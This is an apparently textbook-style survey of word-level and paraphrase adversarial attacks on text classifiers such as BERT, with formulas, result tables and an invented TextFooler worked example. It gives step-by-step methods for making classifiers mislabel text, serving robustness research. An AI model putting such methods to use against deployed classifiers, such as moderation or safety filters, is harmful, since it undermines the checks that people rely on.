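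The 75% figure also depends on the automatic sense tagger. If the tagger assigns "recommend" to the wrong sense, the audit counts "commend" as a mistake. Tagging errors probably raise the figure more than they lower it, because most of the pooled synonyms belong to other senses, and a tagger that picked senses at random would make most replacements look wrong. The audit also relies on WordNet, and Chiang and Lee acknowledge that some of its entries may be imperfect. They also point out that a synonym in the right sense may not fit the words next to it, which would make the 20% figure too high. Having people check a few hundred of the replacements would show how far off the figures are.

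The audit also assesses meaning and provides little evidence about whether the labels still apply. In one PWWS text, an article mentions a poisoned politician's "lineage" instead of his "blood". This is nonsense as a report, but the article still belongs under world news. A classifier that assigns it to another topic has made a mistake, although nobody would write such a text.

Chiang and Lee's first recommendation is to identify a word's sense before looking up synonyms. That would remove "urge" and "advocate" from the example above, if the tagger is right. It would also leave the attack with a single candidate, and attacks with fewer candidates succeed less often.

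### Nearest neighbours and the problem of antonyms

Word vectors supply many more candidates than dictionaries do. Programs learn them from large collections of text on the assumption that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. GloVe is a widely used set of these vectors. An attack can compare a word's vector with every other vector in the vocabulary and take the closest words, called its nearest neighbours, as candidates. Unlike WordNet, this method always returns candidates, even for names and slang, and the designer can choose how many.

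But opposites also occur in similar contexts. A restaurant can be expensive or inexpensive, and a wind can come from the east or the west. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the nearest GloVe neighbours of three words, before and after its correction.

| Word | Nearest neighbours before | Nearest neighbours after |
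|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

An attack using the uncorrected vectors could change "expensive" to "inexpensive" and count the classifier's new answer as an error. Mrkšić and colleagues corrected the vectors for a different purpose, dialogue systems that help people find, say, a restaurant, where confusing "cheap" with "expensive" makes the answer wrong.

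### Counter-fitting

Their method, counter-fitting, adjusts trained word vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two vectors as $d(u, v) = 1 - \cos(u, v)$, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Let $\mathbf{v}_i$ be the original vector of word $i$ and $\mathbf{v}'_i$ its new one. The method searches for new vectors that minimise the sum of three terms, which the paper weights equally.

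The first cost pushes antonyms apart. $A$ is the list of antonym pairs:

$$\sum_{(u,w) \in A} \max\left(0,\ 1 - d(\mathbf{v}'_u, \mathbf{v}'_w)\right)$$

The second pulls synonyms together, where $S$ is the list of synonym pairs:

$$\sum_{(u,w) \in S} d(\mathbf{v}'_u, \mathbf{v}'_w)$$

The third preserves what the vectors had already learned from text. $N(i)$ is the set of words that were within a distance of 0.2 of word $i$ at the start, while $d_{ij}$ and $d'_{ij}$ are the distances between words $i$ and $j$ before and after the adjustment:

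$$\sum_{i} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \max\left(0,\ d'_{ij} - d_{ij}\right)$$

For example, two antonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.7, and so a distance of 0.3, add 0.7 to the first term of the objective. This amount falls to zero once their vectors are at right angles. Two synonyms at the same distance add 0.3 to the second term, and this falls to zero when their vectors point in the same direction. The third term rises only when old neighbours move further apart than they were originally. As a result, a word that moves away from its antonym tends to take its neighbours along, even if they appear in neither list.

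The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The synonyms came from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and the antonyms from PPDB and WordNet. The adjustment takes under two minutes on a laptop.

Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between GloVe's similarity scores and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58, still well below the average of 0.78 that individual raters reached against the same combined ratings. Adding only the WordNet antonyms raised the correlation to 0.52, compared with 0.46 for adding only the PPDB synonyms.

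### What counter-fitted neighbours look like in an attack

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced an early attack that takes its candidates from counter-fitted GloVe vectors, "to ensure that the nearest neighbors are synonyms". TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, also uses counter-fitted vectors and treats a word's 50 nearest neighbours above a minimum similarity as its synonyms. Counter-fitting cannot guarantee that near neighbours are synonyms. In the table above, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "afford", and those of "British" include "BBC". TextFooler accepts neighbours as distant as the fiftieth.

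Related words that are neither synonyms nor antonyms cause many of the errors. None of the three costs directly pushes such a pair apart, and the third keeps the two words close unless one of them moves for another reason. When Mrkšić and colleagues examined the worst mistakes of another set of vectors, counter-fitting had corrected "north" and "south", but "bride" and "groom" were still far too similar, as were "breakfast" and "dinner". Chiang and Lee print examples of TextFooler's output on AG News in which this kind of error changes facts, with "Singapore" becoming "Malaysia" and a prize of 10 million dollars becoming 10 billion. Such sentences can be grammatical, and a reader without the original may not notice the change.

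Word senses are a problem for word vectors too, because each word has only one vector for all its meanings. Jin and colleagues list sense ambiguity among TextFooler's typical errors, citing "One man shows the ransom money to the other", where the attack replaced "shows" with "testify". For the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", the neighbours of "sets" include "defines" but also "betting", "gambling" and "toys", and those of "team" include "squad" but also "appliance" and "computers". TextFooler changed the headline to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

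WordNet is a less suitable standard for judging these replacements. Chiang and Lee classified 49,510 words that TextFooler had replaced in its attack on BERT and found no antonyms, so counter-fitting had achieved its main purpose of excluding them. About 91% of the replacements were neither WordNet synonyms nor other forms of the original word, and in the 30-word candidate sets they examined, only about one word on average was a synonym in any sense. But WordNet has no synonyms for some words, such as "pie", so this method would reject even "tart". The 91% therefore includes some acceptable replacements, though the printed examples suggest not very many.

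Designers can correct some of this by extending the antonym list. For their restaurant system, Mrkšić and colleagues treated all types of cuisine as antonyms of each other, which pushes "Chinese" away from "Indian". Somebody attacking a news classifier could do the same with countries or number words. Counter-fitting also moves each listed pair regardless of how the two words relate to the rest of the vocabulary. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) addresses this weakness with a method called *Attract-Repel*.

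Some attacks still take candidate words from word vectors. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) propose taking replacements from GloVe vectors to bring the changed text closer in meaning to the original. They say this distinguishes their attack from earlier ones that used genetic algorithms, though the 2018 attack also combined a genetic algorithm with GloVe. In any attack of this type, it matters whether the vectors are counter-fitted, because plain GloVe vectors give "inexpensive" as a replacement for "expensive".

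### Sememes and a comparison of the three sources

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, looked for a source with more candidates than WordNet and fewer unsuitable ones than word vectors. They used HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. HowNet labels each sense of a word separately. One word may replace another if they are the same part of speech and any sense of one has exactly the same sememes as any sense of the other. However, the matching sense may not be the one used in the sentence.

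Zang and colleagues compared the three sources on IMDB, SNLI and SST-2, another collection of single-sentence film reviews. Their example is "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish". The vector-based method in this comparison also filters its candidates with a language model.

| Source | Candidates for "pie" | Average candidates per word, depending on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| counter-fitted vectors | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake | 3.3 to 3.4 |
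| WordNet | none | 3.1 to 3.6 |
| sememes | 63 words, including cake, pizza, cheese, ham and popcorn | 11.0 to 13.9 |

Zang and colleagues regard many of the sememe candidates as appropriate, but a candidate can differ in meaning from the word it replaces, as pie and popcorn do. Only about 2,000 sememes describe a much larger number of words, so many different foods inevitably get the same description. This may not matter in a film review, since swapping one food for another rarely affects the verdict.

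More candidates gave the attack more chances to succeed. With the same simple search method, attacks on BERT on SST-2 succeeded 56.2% of the time with word vectors, 64.6% with WordNet and 74.8% with sememes. On SNLI, the rates were 42.4%, 52.7% and 66.3%.

Zang and colleagues also asked people to label 200 attacked SST-2 reviews, this time pairing each source with its own search method. For attacks on BERT, the readers' labels matched the original label in 74.5% of cases with vectors, 66.5% with WordNet and 72.0% with sememes. The differences between the attacks were not statistically significant, but all three were significantly below the 90.0% for unchanged reviews. On this dataset, sememes therefore provided more candidates than the other sources without measurably reducing agreement with the original label. When they relaxed the limits on the vector-based attack, its success rate against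 BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, while agreement with the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

The same may not be true for SNLI, where they did not ask people to label the results. A premise about a woman eating a pie entails "a woman is eating a pie" but not "a woman is eating popcorn", so a swap that is harmless in a film review can change the correct label in SNLI.

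## Letting language models propose the changes

A dictionary or a set of word vectors offers the same replacements for "recommend" in every sentence. In 2020, three attacks, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, took candidates from a masked language model instead, because it ranks words by how well they fit a particular sentence. But a word can fit a sentence well and still reverse its meaning, so these attacks need another way to preserve it.

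### Hiding a word and re-predicting a visible one

Masked language models predict hidden words from the words around them. Given "the film was ___", BERT returns a probability for each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. An attack can hide a word of the original text and use the most probable entries as candidate replacements.

"Good" and "awful" can be equally fluent in the same sentence, and the language model can't determine which one the reviewer wrote because the attack has hidden that word. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) acknowledge this problem in *BAE* with the example "the food was good", where BERT may propose "bad" in place of "good". Word vectors have many faults, but methods that use them start from the word they replace. In a long review, other sentences may reveal the reviewer's opinion, but a single sentence often gives little evidence of it.

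One partial remedy is to leave the word visible. This is possible because a masked language model returns probabilities for every position, even where no word is hidden. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the example "I like the cat." If the attack hides "cat", the model may just as well predict "dog", but they expect the predictions to stay closer to the meaning of "cat" if the word is left in place. Chiang and Lee call hiding the word mask-infilling and leaving it visible reconstruction.

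In the original papers, BAE and CLARE hide the word being replaced, while BERT-Attack leaves it visible. The code in TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* matches these descriptions, but some later papers differ. Chiang and Lee write that BERT-Attack hides the word and BAE leaves it visible. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CLARE, also describes BERT-Attack as filling in a masked word. The confusion may have arisen because BERT-Attack does hide words earlier, when it measures how much each one matters to the target classifier.

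### BERT-Attack

BERT-Attack uses one copy of BERT to find replacements that fool another copy, which its owners have trained further as a classifier. It works as follows:

1. Hide each word in turn and record how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. The importance of word $w_i$ in text $S$ is $I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S_{\setminus w_i})$, where $o_y$ is the score for the correct label $y$ and $S_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text with $w_i$ hidden. Keep only a set percentage of the most important words.
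2. Run BERT once on the complete original text and store its $K$ most probable entries for every position.
3. Take the most important word and remove common function words from its candidates. In sentiment tasks, also remove antonyms, using the resources that Mrkšić and colleagues compiled for counter-fitting.
4. Try each remaining candidate on the classifier. If one changes the label, stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's score most and go on to the next word.

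BERT splits rare words into pieces, which complicates the second step. If each of $t$ pieces has $K$ predictions, there are $K^t$ combinations. With $K = 48$, the value Chiang and Lee list for this attack, a word in two pieces has 2,304 combinations. BERT-Attack ranks them by perplexity and keeps the best $K$. The code in TextAttack also sorts them, but it discards the sorted list and keeps the first combinations it generated, so it runs a slightly different attack.

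Li, Ma and colleagues tested BERT-Attack against BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts per dataset and compared it with TextFooler. Each cell in the following table gives BERT-Attack's figure first and TextFooler's second.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Share of words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% / 6.6% | 4.1% / 12.8% | 273 / 743 |
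| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% / 13.6% | 4.4% / 6.1% | 454 / 1,134 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% / 12.5% | 15.4% / 22.0% | 213 / 357 |
| SNLI, hypothesis changed | 89.4% | 7.4% / 4.0% | 12.4% / 18.5% | 16 / 60 |
| SNLI, premise changed | 89.4% | 16.1% / 20.8% | 9.3% / 33.4% | 30 / 142 |
| MultiNLI (matched), hypothesis changed | 85.1% | 7.9% / 9.6% | 8.8% / 15.2% | 19 / 78 |
| MultiNLI (matched), premise changed | 85.1% | 11.9% / 25.3% | 7.9% / 26.5% | 44 / 152 |

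The gain in success is small except on premises. BERT-Attack stands out more for changing fewer words and sending fewer queries. It is also faster, taking 16 seconds per IMDB review where TextFooler took 42, because it runs the language model only once. But this means BERT makes all its predictions from the original wording, so its prediction for the fifth word may no longer fit once the attack has replaced the first four.

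In one published example, the premise "Some rooms have balconies" becomes "Many rooms have balconies", while the hypothesis remains "All of the rooms have balconies off of them". The dataset's label is contradiction, but the change switches the classifier's prediction to neutral. People who labelled the original a contradiction presumably took "some" to mean "not all", and would read "many" the same way. On a strictly logical reading, however, neither premise contradicts the hypothesis, so neutral is the correct label for both. In another example, "i highly recommend it" becomes "i inordinately recommend it", which still sounds favourable but is not something a reviewer would write.

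Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of BERT-Attack's candidates are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it, but the method removes antonyms only in sentiment tasks. Antonyms can do just as much damage in entailment, where changing "awake" to "asleep" can turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradicted one. Li, Ma and colleagues prefer to attack premises because they expect predictions from context to be less reasonable in very short texts such as hypotheses.

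BERT-Attack reports that increasing $K$, the number of replacements the language model proposes for each word, made the attack more successful while similarity scores from a sentence encoder dropped by less than 2%. The paper concludes that the extra candidates were all reasonable. But the scores would also be stable if the encoder hardly reacted when a single word was replaced, so human readers are still needed to confirm that the meaning was preserved.

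### BAE

BAE ranks words by deleting each one and measuring how much the classifier's probability for the correct label falls. It then hides the most important word and uses BERT to generate the 50 most probable replacements. It keeps only those that are the same part of speech as the original, are not common function words and, in sentiment tasks, are not antonyms. The new text's sentence embedding must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original's. If several candidates flip the label, BAE uses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original by this measure. Unlike BERT-Attack, BAE runs the language model again for each word on the text as changed so far, so later candidates depend on earlier replacements.

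BAE can also insert words, by placing a blank to the left or right of an important word and having BERT fill it. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested four modes: replacing a word, inserting one beside it, doing either, or replacing the word and then inserting another. The table gives the accuracy of their BERT classifier after each attack.

| Dataset | Before attack | TextFooler | Replace | Insert | Either | Replace, then insert |
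|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 20.3% | 19.2% |

Garg and Ramakrishnan present BAE as a stronger attack than TextFooler, but against BERT this is true mainly of the modes that can insert words. With replacement alone, BAE was weaker than TextFooler on all four of these datasets and on two of three others. They suggest that this is because the classifier and the language model both started as the same BERT, so the words BERT predicts may hardly disturb the classifier. TextAttack's *bae garg 2019* implements only the replace mode, so results obtained with it don't show how well the stronger modes work.

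BAE's "Yelp" and "IMDB" datasets contain short texts averaging 12 and 18 words, while the reviews that BERT-Attack changed under the same names averaged 157 and 215 words. The after-attack accuracies of the two attacks on "IMDB" are therefore not comparable. BAE also used 100 test examples from each dataset, so a single text changes its accuracy by one percentage point.

The published examples show how language models improve the altered text. BERT labelled three altered versions of "This film offers many delights and surprises" negative. TextFooler's version was "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". BAE's replace mode produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", which is a normal English sentence, though "enough" is fainter praise than "many". Its insert mode produced "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which is clearly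 favourable even if "film platform" is odd.

Inserting words keeps all the original words in order, which produces high similarity scores. Texts from the replace-then-insert mode scored as more similar to the originals than texts from the replace mode, but human readers found them less natural and more often assigned them a different sentiment from the original. Garg and Ramakrishnan see this as a failing of the sentence encoder. The mismatch can arise because an inserted word can change a sentence's meaning while leaving every original word in place.

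### CLARE

CLARE can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. Li, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a news report about a "cybersecurity chief":

- Replace hides "cybersecurity" and might fill the blank with "security", "surveillance" or "encryption".
- Insert puts a blank between the two words and might fill it with "technology" or "defense".
- Merge hides both words behind a single blank and might fill it with "chief", "consultant" or "scientist". If it restores one of the two hidden words, it has in effect deleted the other.

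All three fill their blanks from a candidate set with two conditions:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{z \in \mathcal{V} : p(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k,\ \mathrm{sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell\}$$

$\mathcal{V}$ is the language model's vocabulary, $\tilde{x}$ is the text with the blank, and $\tilde{x}_z$ is the text with $z$ filled in. The first condition tests whether the word fits, and the second tests whether the new text resembles the original. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reuses CLARE's settings, which it gives as $k = 0.005$ and $\ell = 0.7$. Because the probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 words can meet the first condition for any blank. Chiang and Lee put the average size of the candidate set at 42.

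For each blank, CLARE picks the candidate that most lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label. It then keeps only the most damaging of the three operations at each position, which prevents it from merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then changing that to "Boston". It applies the chosen changes, most damaging first, until the label flips or it reaches a limit on the number of changes. Like BERT-Attack, it chooses all its changes based on the original text. The three operations together could turn any text into any other, so only the two thresholds and the limit on changes keep CLARE's output close to the original.

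Li, Zhang and colleagues compared CLARE with the earlier attacks on classifiers built on BERT, using 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Attack | Success rate, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp | Success rate, AG News | Words changed, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 56.1% | 23.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 63.4% | 7.9% |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 79.1% | 6.1% |

These success rates are far below those in the BERT-Attack paper, where the attack cut the classifier's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 10.6%, a success rate of 88.7%. Here the same attack on the same kind of model had a success rate of 63.4%. Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the same similarity test around the changed word to every attack, used texts of at most 100 words and kept the punctuation, having found that a classifier is more vulnerable without it. Any of these choices could account for part of the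 gap. Because a success rate depends on the settings as well as the attack, a new attack should be compared only with baselines run under the same conditions.

They also tested CLARE on AG News with parts switched off. Merging alone succeeded on 47.2% of texts, replacing alone on 66.7% and inserting alone on 68.1%. Removing the similarity threshold raised the full attack's success rate from 79.1% to 82.4%. Removing the requirement that a word fit its context raised it to 95.7%, even though the attack then chose from only 200 random words per blank, which still had to pass the similarity test. Requiring plausible words therefore lowers the success rate far more than requiring similarity does, and the similarity test is weak enough to let through random words that fool the classifier nearly every time.

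Changing CLARE's language model made little difference to its success rate, which was 78.4% with BERT and 79.3% with RoBERTa, a related model of similar size. The difference is consistent with Garg and Ramakrishnan's idea that BERT is badly suited to attacking BERT, but it's too small to support it much.

CLARE's best changes use context that a dictionary doesn't have. In a report that Sprint was in talks with Qualcomm about "a network the chipmaker is building", CLARE replaced "the chipmaker" with "Qualcomm", which reads well and refers to the same company. In the same sentence, however, it changed "live television" to "cable television", which alters the facts but not the article's topic.

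Other changes affect the label itself. One MultiNLI premise describes someone who says a magic word, "but nothing happened", and the hypothesis is that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. CLARE inserted "unexpected" before "happened", and the classifier switched from the original label, neutral, to contradiction. A reader could well agree, since the new premise suggests that the spell worked. In a Yelp review, a server's inexperience "did not impact our service at all", and CLARE replaced "impact" with "enhance". This turns a defence of the server into a mild complaint, although the review as a whole is still positive.

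Crowdworkers compared the two attacks on 300 AG News texts and judged CLARE's version closer in meaning in 56% of responses and TextFooler's in 16%. However, they were instructed to ignore changes to names and numbers. This may be reasonable when judging whether a story still belongs under sport, but it leaves out some of the most serious changes to a news report's meaning.

### What 30 candidates contain

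The examples above are texts that attacks selected, so they show little of what the language model offered. Chiang and Lee examined the candidate sets directly. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced when attacking BERT on AG News and collected 30 candidates for each one from three sources. They discarded punctuation and incomplete word pieces, then sorted the rest using WordNet. The table gives the average number of each type per set of 30.

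| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the same word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

In every hundred sets (3,000 candidates), about eight candidates were synonyms in the right sense when the word was hidden, 14 when it was left visible, and 22 when the candidates came from counter-fitted vectors. The papers' attributions are reversed, so the middle row (word hidden) describes the method behind BAE, and the bottom row (word visible) describes the method behind BERT-Attack. CLARE also hides the word, but it uses a smaller version of RoBERTa and no fixed number of candidates, so the middle row is only a rough guide to it.

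Leaving the word visible brings the predictions closer to it, as Li, Ma and colleagues expected. The number of synonyms for any sense of the word rises from 0.44 to 0.72 per set, but the number of antonyms rises by about the same proportion, from 0.06 to 0.09. The model evidently tends to predict words related to the visible one, including its opposites.

The table shows no clear advantage for BERT over the counter-fitted vectors in picking the right sense, although a language model should do better because it can use the whole sentence. Right-sense synonyms make up 18% of all synonyms for the vectors, 18% for BERT with the word hidden and 19% with it visible. The counts for BERT are small, and the program that identifies word senses makes mistakes, so these results don't prove that context fails to help. But they do weaken the claim that predicting from context is enough to select a suitable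 synonym.

WordNet is an even stricter standard here than it was for word vectors. "Qualcomm" would count as "everything else" for "chipmaker", although it was a good replacement, and so would any other word that fits only in its particular sentence. The candidates in the last column are therefore not all bad, but people would have to read them in their sentences to judge how many are bad.

Chiang and Lee counted candidates before any attack had filtered them, and a good filter could still remove the bad ones. Some of BAE's outputs suggest that its filters often fail. In one report about painkillers, BAE changed the claim that arthritis patients "take Bextra or Celebrex" to "take cd or i".

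### Rewriting whole sentences

An attack can also rewrite an entire sentence, which allows changes in word order that a series of single-word replacements is unlikely to find. Checking the meaning then becomes harder, because there may be no matching pairs of words to compare.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, tried to restore the small, measurable steps that make attacks on images convenient. They trained a generator $G$ that turns a vector of 100 numbers into a sentence, and an inverter $I$ that finds a vector for an existing sentence. The attack looks for the nearest vector whose sentence gets a different answer from the classifier $f$:

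$$x^* = G(z^*), \quad z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \ \text{ such that } \ f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

In practice, the method samples 100 vectors close to the original, generates a sentence from each and queries the classifier. If no prediction changes, it widens the search by a small step and tries again. Because the generator was trained on SNLI, its sentences tend to read like SNLI captions.

Distance between vectors is the only safeguard for meaning in this formula, and it is a poor one. In one example, the premise describes a man in jean shorts grilling, and the original hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog". For three different classifiers, the attack produced "The man is walking by the dog", "The person is walking a dog" and "A man is winning a race". The last sentence probably still contradicts the premise, so the classifier that switched to neutral may have been wrong. That makes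 the sentence usable as a test of an entailment classifier, but it is not a paraphrase of the original because it no longer mentions a dog.

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a model on over 50 million pairs of English paraphrases. Two of them, John Wieting and Kevin Gimpel, had made the pairs earlier by translating the Czech half of a Czech-English collection into English and pairing each translation with the original English sentence. A parser recorded the grammatical structure of both sentences in each pair. The trained model takes a sentence and a target structure and produces a paraphrase with that structure. For example, it turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief".

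The attack uses ten structures, chosen at random from the 20 most common. Some don't suit the sentence, and in the burglar example an unsuitable one produced "look at the time the thief comes". Two filters are meant to remove such failures. One requires a minimum overlap in word sequences, and the other requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, measured with a sentence encoder trained on paraphrases.

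Iyyer and colleagues then had three crowdworkers rate each of 100 paraphrases that had passed the filters. Of the ratings, 62.3% were "grammatical paraphrase", 19.3% "ungrammatical paraphrase" and 18.3% "no paraphrase". Ordinary translation into Czech and back had similar ratings of 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%. Controlling the structure therefore did no measurable harm, but with either method almost one paraphrase in five had lost the meaning despite the filters.

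These ratings are for paraphrases in general, but an attack keeps only those that change the classifier's answer. It succeeds if any of up to ten paraphrases does so. If each had an independent 18.3% chance of losing the meaning, 87% of sentences would have at least one such failure in ten paraphrases. Paraphrases of the same sentence aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. But a change in meaning can rightly change a classifier's answer, so failed paraphrases are likely to be more common among the successes than among the 100 that people rated. Anyone evaluating a paraphrase attack should have people check the successful texts.

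Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also generated paraphrases by translating through other languages, and scored how likely each was to be equivalent to the original. They then generalised the paraphrases that changed a model's answer into short rules, such as replacing "movie" with "film", and had people reject rules that alter the meaning. People judge each rule rather than every text it applies to, which makes human checking practical. However, the method suits simple, frequent substitutions best, and a rule that preserves the meaning of most sentences can still change it in a particular one.

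## Searching for changes that flip the prediction, with TextFooler worked through

An attack cannot try every combination of candidates, so its success depends on its search method as well as the candidates themselves. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, ranks the words in the text once, then works down the ranking without returning to a word it has changed. BERT-Attack and BAE search in much the same way.

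### TextFooler's steps

Let $F(X)$ be the label that the classifier gives to text $X$, and $F_Y(X)$ its score for the correct label $Y$. TextFooler deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and queries the classifier with the shortened text $X_{\setminus w_i}$. The importance of the word is

$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}) & \text{if } F(X_{\setminus w_i}) = Y \\[4pt] \left[F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\right] + \left[F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\right] & \text{if } F(X_{\setminus w_i}) = \bar Y \neq Y \end{cases}$$

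In the first case, deleting the word doesn't change the predicted label, and the word's importance is the drop in the correct label's score. In the second case, the deletion changes the label to $\bar Y$, and the formula adds the rise in the new label's score to that drop.

With two labels whose scores add up to 1, the rise equals the drop, so the second case doubles the importance. The doubling never changes the ranking, because a deletion that flips the label always lowers the correct score further than one that doesn't. With three labels, adding the rise can change the ranking. Suppose an entailment classifier gives a pair 0.60 for entailment, 0.25 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction. Deleting one word changes the scores to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, which flips the label and gives an importance of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. Deleting another changes them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, which doesn't flip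 the label and gives an importance of 0.24. The first word ranks higher, but ranking by the drop alone would put the second word first.

The rest of the attack runs as follows:

1. Sort the words by importance and remove stop words, which are common function words such as "the", "when" and "none". Replacing these tends to wreck the grammar.
2. Take the most important remaining word and collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
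3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, according to an automatic tagger.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard it if the new text scores below a minimum similarity. The score is the cosine between vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a widely used sentence encoder.
5. Query the classifier with the surviving versions. If any of them gets a wrong label, return the one most similar to the original and stop.
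6. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score, if any candidate lowers it, and go on to the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

The part-of-speech filter in step 3 can fail. Jin and colleagues report that "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle", and they attribute the error to "biking" being both a noun and a verb.

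The TextFooler paper also describes step 4 in two ways. In the prose, the attack compares each new version with the original text, but in the pseudocode it compares each one with the current version, which may already contain several replacements. If the attack follows the pseudocode, every replacement can pass the test even as the text drifts far from the original. Anyone reimplementing the attack has to choose one of the two comparisons and should report which one they used.

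### An invented example

The review, candidates and numbers in this example are invented. A classifier gives the review "a clever film with superb acting" a score of 0.95 for positive. TextFooler first deletes each word, one at a time.

| Deleted word | Score for positive | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| clever | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| film | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| with | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| superb | 0.62 | 0.33 |
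| acting | 0.88 | 0.07 |

No deletion flips the label, so the first case of the formula applies to every word. Without the stop words "a" and "with", the order is "superb", "clever", "acting", "film". Suppose each word has five candidates and the minimum similarity to the original is 0.80.

| Word | Candidate | Similarity | Score for positive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superbly | – | – | discarded, an adverb |
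| superb | glamorous | 0.74 | – | discarded, too dissimilar |
| superb | magnificent | 0.93 | 0.90 | |
| superb | splendid | 0.92 | 0.81 | |
| superb | terrific | 0.91 | 0.74 | kept, lowest score |
| clever | cleverness | – | – | discarded, a noun |
| clever | tricky | 0.76 | – | discarded, too dissimilar |
| clever | smart | 0.87 | 0.66 | |
| clever | shrewd | 0.86 | 0.47 | flips the label, returned |
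| clever | cunning | 0.83 | 0.38 | flips the label |

The result is "a shrewd film with terrific acting", which the classifier labels negative, although most people would still call it praise. "Cunning" lowers the score further, but TextFooler picks the most similar candidate among those that flip the label. The attack changed two of six words and used 13 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and six for candidates that passed the filters.

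TextFooler doesn't go back to check whether each replacement was necessary, so its output can contain unneeded changes. In this example, perhaps "a shrewd film with superb acting" would have flipped the label too.

### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table adds an estimate of the number of words changed, which is the average text length multiplied by the share of words changed.

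| Dataset | BERT accuracy before | After | Share of words changed | Words changed (estimate) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 | 1,134 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 1 or 2 | 60 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 104 | 4,403 |

Jin and colleagues write that successful attacks on IMDB changed ten words or fewer per review. That fits their results for a convolutional network, an older kind of classifier that looks for short runs of words. Changing 3.5% of the words reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. But the attack on BERT changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in an average review.

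Ranking the words of an average MR sentence takes about 20 of the 166 queries, and the rest are used to test candidates. The similarity filter stops few attacks. Without it, BERT's accuracy would have fallen to 6.2% instead of 11.5% on MR, and to 3.6% instead of 4.0% on SNLI.

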